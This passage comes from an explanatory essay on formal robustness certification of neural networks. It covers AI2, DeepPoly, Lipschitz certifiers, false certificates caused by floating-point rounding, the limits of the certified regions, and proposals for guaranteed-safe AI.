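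Using exact arithmetic only in the verifier would give correct results about the real-number network, but those results might not hold for the deployed network, which would still round.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) present a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They proved that the code meets its specification. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

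Like *LipNeXt*, the certifier uses Lipschitz constants, with a separate constant Lⱼ for the lead over each rival label j. It certifies an input if the lead over every rival j exceeds Lⱼ·ε. Once the constants are known, the check needs only one run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks.

Verifying a certifier's code protects against ordinary programming errors as well as rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier certifier of the same type, by Klas Leino and colleagues, and found a bug that could make its Lipschitz constants far too small. On an MNIST network they had prepared to trigger the bug, the earlier certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which it had certified as robust.

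Arithmetic with exact fractions is slow. According to Murray, computing the constants for one CIFAR-10 network takes tens of hours. The guarantee also holds only if the network itself runs in real arithmetic, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge.

### Accidents and attacks

Murray tested how much this last assumption matters, using networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier uses one set of constants for the whole network, so its bounds are usually loose. Even so, a search produced false certificates on all three networks tested, which were for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The false certificates were for minuscule regions, with ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

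Murray then looked for false certificates that a user might encounter. For every test image certified at the usual ε (0.3 for MNIST), an attack searched the certified region for an image with ordinary pixel values and a different label. It found none on any of the three networks. Rounding errors can make one of these certificates false only if they exceed both the slack in the check and the looseness of the bounds, and in normally trained networks they are far too small.

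The result changed when Murray altered the networks' constants in a way that barely affects the real-number calculation but makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates (0.25%) were false, as were at least 2.5% of the certificates for Fashion MNIST and 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The true rates could be higher because the attack can miss adversarial examples.

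Rounding is unlikely to produce a false certificate by accident for an ordinary 32-bit network at the usual ε, but someone who controls the weights can produce one fairly easily. This would matter to a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, as Jia and Rinard also point out.

The evidence on accidental errors is limited to three networks and one rather loose certifier. A complete verifier has no such looseness to absorb rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks without any attack. Lower precision also increases the risk. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's search found false certificates at ε between about 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic.

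Most current verifiers do not account for the network's rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among those that assume real arithmetic throughout. The certified accuracies reported for α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet therefore apply, strictly speaking, to idealised versions of the networks.

### Allowing for rounding in the certificate

Murray's own certifier allows for the network's rounding errors. No Lipschitz constant can cover them, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier therefore keeps the real-number constant and adds a separate limit D on how much rounding can change the lead anywhere in the region. In simplified form, the check becomes

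lead > L·ε + D.

A larger D means fewer certificates. Murray reduces D by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring how far the 32-bit results deviate from the 64-bit ones. The table compares the resulting certified accuracy with that of GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits, here sorted into either 47 or 62 classes.

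| Test images | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 0.00% |

GPUPoly's allowance for rounding grows with every multiplication in its analysis, and in 32-bit arithmetic it becomes so large that almost no certificates remain on four of the five networks. The comparison in the real-arithmetic columns is less even. All five networks were trained for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's method, but GPUPoly had to certify a smaller region around each image, which is easier. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was taken into account.

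Murray's certifier is also fast. It computes the constants for the CIFAR-10 network in about 20 seconds and then checks each image in a few milliseconds on a laptop. It certified nothing at the usual ε on the manipulated networks. This is safe, but it means the certifier rejected many images that may well be robust.

A proof checker has confirmed the theory, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory assumes standard floating-point rules. Some chips and software depart from those rules by merging operations or using special low-precision formats, which Murray leaves to future work. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither Murray's certifier nor GPUPoly could certify any images.

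## 2018 to 2026: What a certificate says about safety in use

Even if every certificate is true of the network as it actually runs, a user who wants a safe system still has to know how many inputs have certificates, whether the changes that occur in practice fall inside the perturbation regions, and whether the label that stays the same across each region is correct.

### From ten images to the next one

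On the MNIST convolutional network, AI2 proved local robustness for eight of ten images at δ = 0.025, and again for eight of ten at δ = 0.045. If those ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of new images on which AI2 could prove robustness would run from about 44% to 97%. This interval leaves out any share at which the chance of eight or more successes in ten, or of eight or fewer, would be below 2.5%.

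The ten images may not have been a random sample. Gehr and colleagues write that they "selected" them but don't say how, whereas they describe the 20 images in their comparison of defences as randomly chosen. If they picked the ten for clarity or variety, the interval doesn't apply.

Later researchers removed this weakness by testing 10,000 images at a time, which leaves a certified accuracy of 66% uncertain by only about one percentage point either way. But the estimate still assumes that new inputs resemble the test images. If the camera is replaced or its lens gets dirty, nothing can be inferred about the new pictures from the old figure. The existing certificates are still true, but they apply to pictures that the network may never receive again.

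A user could instead run the verifier on each input as it arrives. AI2 is usually too slow for this, but the fastest Lipschitz certifiers are fast enough.

Another option is to prove robustness for all inputs at once, including those nobody has collected yet. Anagha Athavale and colleagues in Vienna do this by requiring robustness only where the network is confident in its answer, as TU Wien's *Artificial intelligence with guaranteed safety and fairness* explains. Without this limit, any network that uses more than one label would fail, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close together. The method gives no guarantee where confidence is low, and a confident answer can still be wrong.

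### Changes outside the region

Suppose DeepZ has certified one MNIST image for a region like those in Singh and colleagues' tests, where every pixel can change by up to 0.1. If someone changes a single pixel by 0.11 and leaves the other 783 alone, the new image lies outside the region. The network may still give it the same label, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. Yet the certificate does cover an image in which all 784 pixels have changed by 0.1, a total change more than 700 times as large. AI2's brightening regions are narrower still, since they don't allow any pixel to get darker.

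A certified region can also look larger than it is because of how distance is measured. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for converting between measures. For example, a certificate for an MNIST image might cover every set of pixel changes whose squares add up to at most 1. If an attacker can alter all 784 pixels, that certificate guarantees protection only against changes of up to 1/√784, or about 0.036, per pixel.

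In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that real attackers have no reason to stay inside the small regions that certificates cover. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small changes, including some on certified defences but not the AI2 paper. Security is the stated motive for many of them, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need a change too small to notice, but found no compelling example.

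The most common example in those papers is an attacker subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could just put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily to evade a copyright filter, since their viewers won't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch, so there is no original image to define a region around.

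Gilmer and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained with the method that the AI2 paper calls MMSTV, which had done far better than the other defences in Gehr and colleagues' comparison. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that the digit stayed easy to read, and the network failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, and typically took six attempts. AI2's proofs for that defence concern only the fast gradient sign attack, so neither result contradicts them.

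An attacker may be able to cause an error without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the network gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images, as certified training does, make it easier.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with the others on this point. He argues that errors matter more for security when they are easy to find and repeat. The fast gradient sign attack searches a tiny part of the space of images, but on most undefended networks it reliably finds an error there. On this view, AI2's proofs against that attack are worth more than the size of their regions suggests. Whether they justify a loss of accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attackers target the network.

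Gehr and colleagues note that zonotopes can enclose rotations and shifts as well as changes in brightness. The SRI Lab has since published work on certifying networks against geometric and spatial changes, some of it co-written by Gehr. This helps with accidental changes such as a tilted camera, because an engineer can estimate their range, but it helps less against an attacker, who can look for a change that the certificate doesn't cover.

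### Regions that are too large

Enlarging the region eventually causes the opposite problem. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies changes that turn a picture of one digit into a picture of another without changing the network's label. If a region contains such a picture, a robustness certificate for that region proves that the network mislabels it.

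Researchers tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. A program blended each of 100 test images with a picture of a different digit, keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images.

| Images altered by up to 0.4 per pixel | People agreed on a new digit | Network agreed with people |
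|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network kept the original label for 96 of the program's 100 images. It therefore looked extremely robust when measured against those labels, but people no longer accepted many of them. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct. The mistake is assuming that a change of up to 0.4 never alters what the picture shows.

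Choosing a better ε doesn't fully solve this. Suppose we know the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5. A region smaller than that leaves out larger changes that would keep the picture a 3, such as moving the digit sideways. A larger region contains a 5 that the network must call a 3. Tramèr and colleagues altered images and found that even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 did worse on them than an undefended network.

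A better measure of distance would always place pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as recognising the digits. With such a measure, a program could store one example of each digit and correctly label every new picture by its nearest example.

They don't discuss AI2, and its original experiments largely avoid the problem. Brightening nearly white pixels to fully white changes each by at most 0.085, which is very unlikely to turn one digit into another. But the brightening regions are safe in this respect because they allow so little change to the image.

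### Certificates for wrong answers

Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct. Researchers can allow for this in experiments, where they know the true labels, by measuring certified accuracy, which counts only images that the network classifies correctly. They can't do this when the network is in use, because nobody knows the true label in advance.

The central objection in Cullen and colleagues' paper is that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is genuine. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a 0 so that the network classifies it as a 9. If the network also classifies every nearby picture as a 9, a verifier run by the receiving system will certify the altered picture, and the certificate will be true.

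A certificate for the received picture can show that an attack didn't change the label, if the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε and the certificate covers all such changes. The original picture then lies inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same label, although that label may be wrong. AI2's brightening regions don't support this argument because they contain only brighter versions of the received picture, and the original was darker.

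Cullen and colleagues argue that words like "guarantee" hide these conditions from users, so certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. A company that believes its network is certifiably robust might see no need for other precautions. They add that certificates can help attackers narrow their search by showing them where the label can't change.

Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They accept this but think complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that people who don't understand the limits are also involved in decisions about buying and using AI systems. Both answers depend on how users behave, and they offer no study of people who use certified networks.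 The closest evidence they cite concerns similar promises about data privacy.

They cite DeepZ and DeepPoly, but not AI2. Much of their discussion concerns randomized smoothing, which can produce a certificate for each new input along with the distance it covers. AI2 reveals less, since it only reports whether it has proved robustness for one chosen region, although repeated runs can find the largest region it can prove. It also needs the network's weights, and an attacker who has those can run AI2 themselves. The point about wrong answers applies fully to AI2 if someone runs it on unlabelled inputs, but hardly applies to the published experiments, which used labelled images.

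### How the work reached the public

The ETH group's technical papers are usually specific about what they prove. Singh, Gehr and colleagues describe tools like DeepPoly as proving that a network satisfies "a specific property of interest". Gehr and colleagues write that the MMSTV defence provably eliminates an attack, and add that this claim covers one picture of a 0 and noise of strength up to 0.3.

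*Testing artificial intelligence*, an article about DeepPoly in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, is much looser. It says that the new test "could automatically ensure" the reliability of AI algorithms and that DeepPoly assesses the "global stability" of networks. DeepPoly's robustness proofs are local, and the article never mentions that each one concerns a single input. The photograph shows a driverless shuttle bus, with a caption about trusting the "driver", but the text doesn't connect DeepPoly with the bus.

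These are the magazine's words. Horizons credits Martin Vechev, who led the work, only with saying that DeepPoly is efficient and can handle large networks. It also reports that the group still had to study larger and more complicated distortions.

However, the group's titles are sometimes broader than its theorems. The paper's title refers only to neural networks, but a 2018 talk about AI2, listed on the SRI Lab's project page, had "AI Safety and Robustness" in its title. Few people outside program verification would read "safety" there in the technical sense, which somewhat supports Cullen and colleagues' worry about language.

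### When the property is the safety requirement

Defenders of this research can accept most of these criticisms. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a network safely where security is critical, so it isn't meant to be enough by itself. This argument is convincing for changes that clearly don't alter an input's content, since a network that fails under those is hard to trust with anything else. It doesn't hold for regions as large as the one Tramèr and colleagues examined, where giving the same answer throughout is itself an error.

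The case for proof is much stronger when engineers can write down what the network must do. One example is the networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, for which verifiers can now decide all of the standard benchmark properties. Urban's talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives another example, networks that replace a slower calculation of how far an aircraft needs to stop. The natural requirement is that the network never advises landing when the aircraft can't stop before the end of the runway.

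Urban demonstrates the proof method on a toy network with 12 hidden neurons. The network takes weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope as inputs, and outputs advice either to land or to go around for another attempt. Each input is scaled and can take any value from −1 to 1. The task is to prove that the score for landing is always higher than the score for going around.

Boxes can't prove this, because they show only that the difference between the two scores lies between −6171.35 and 5000. The property is still true. The lower bound comes from assuming that two neurons in the last hidden layer reach their highest values together, which no input can make them do. As in the AI2 paper's worked example, the verifier needs shapes that record how variables are related.

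Properties like this avoid the main weaknesses of local robustness. The proof covers the whole range of permitted conditions, so it doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. Engineers set the limits of that range from what the aircraft is allowed to do, rather than guessing how far an attacker will go. The specification also defines which answer is acceptable, so a network can't satisfy it by being consistently wrong.

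AI2 can express such a property, because the inputs form a box and the requirement is a linear inequality, but Gehr and colleagues tested only local robustness. The phrase "safety certification" therefore describes the method's potential uses better than it describes their experiments.

Even here, the proof covers only the network. Someone has to check that the braking formula is right, that the sensors work, and that the runway is no more slippery than assumed in the formula. In aviation, certification includes that wider review. Cullen and colleagues argue similarly that, in security, a one-off proof can't replace the continuous monitoring of risks called for by ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework.

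### Proofs for general AI systems

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees to far more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, because they may soon be at least as safety-critical. They say that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They think research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible while keeping the systems competitive.

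Their approach combines a verifier with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. AI2 has a verifier and a simple specification, the set C of allowed outputs, but no world model. It can prove that a label stays the same, but it does not represent what happens when a car or a doctor acts on that label.

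Adding a world model would address this gap, but the guarantee would then depend on the model's accuracy. Even in the runway example, an aircraft could overrun despite a correct proof if the braking formula were wrong. A general system would need a model of everything its outputs could affect, including people.

Writing the specification may be harder still. Engineers can define an overrun by comparing two lengths. Tramèr and colleagues showed that even finding a distance measure that reliably separates one handwritten digit from another is as hard as finding a perfect digit classifier, and "harm" is a far less definite category than "a picture of a 3".
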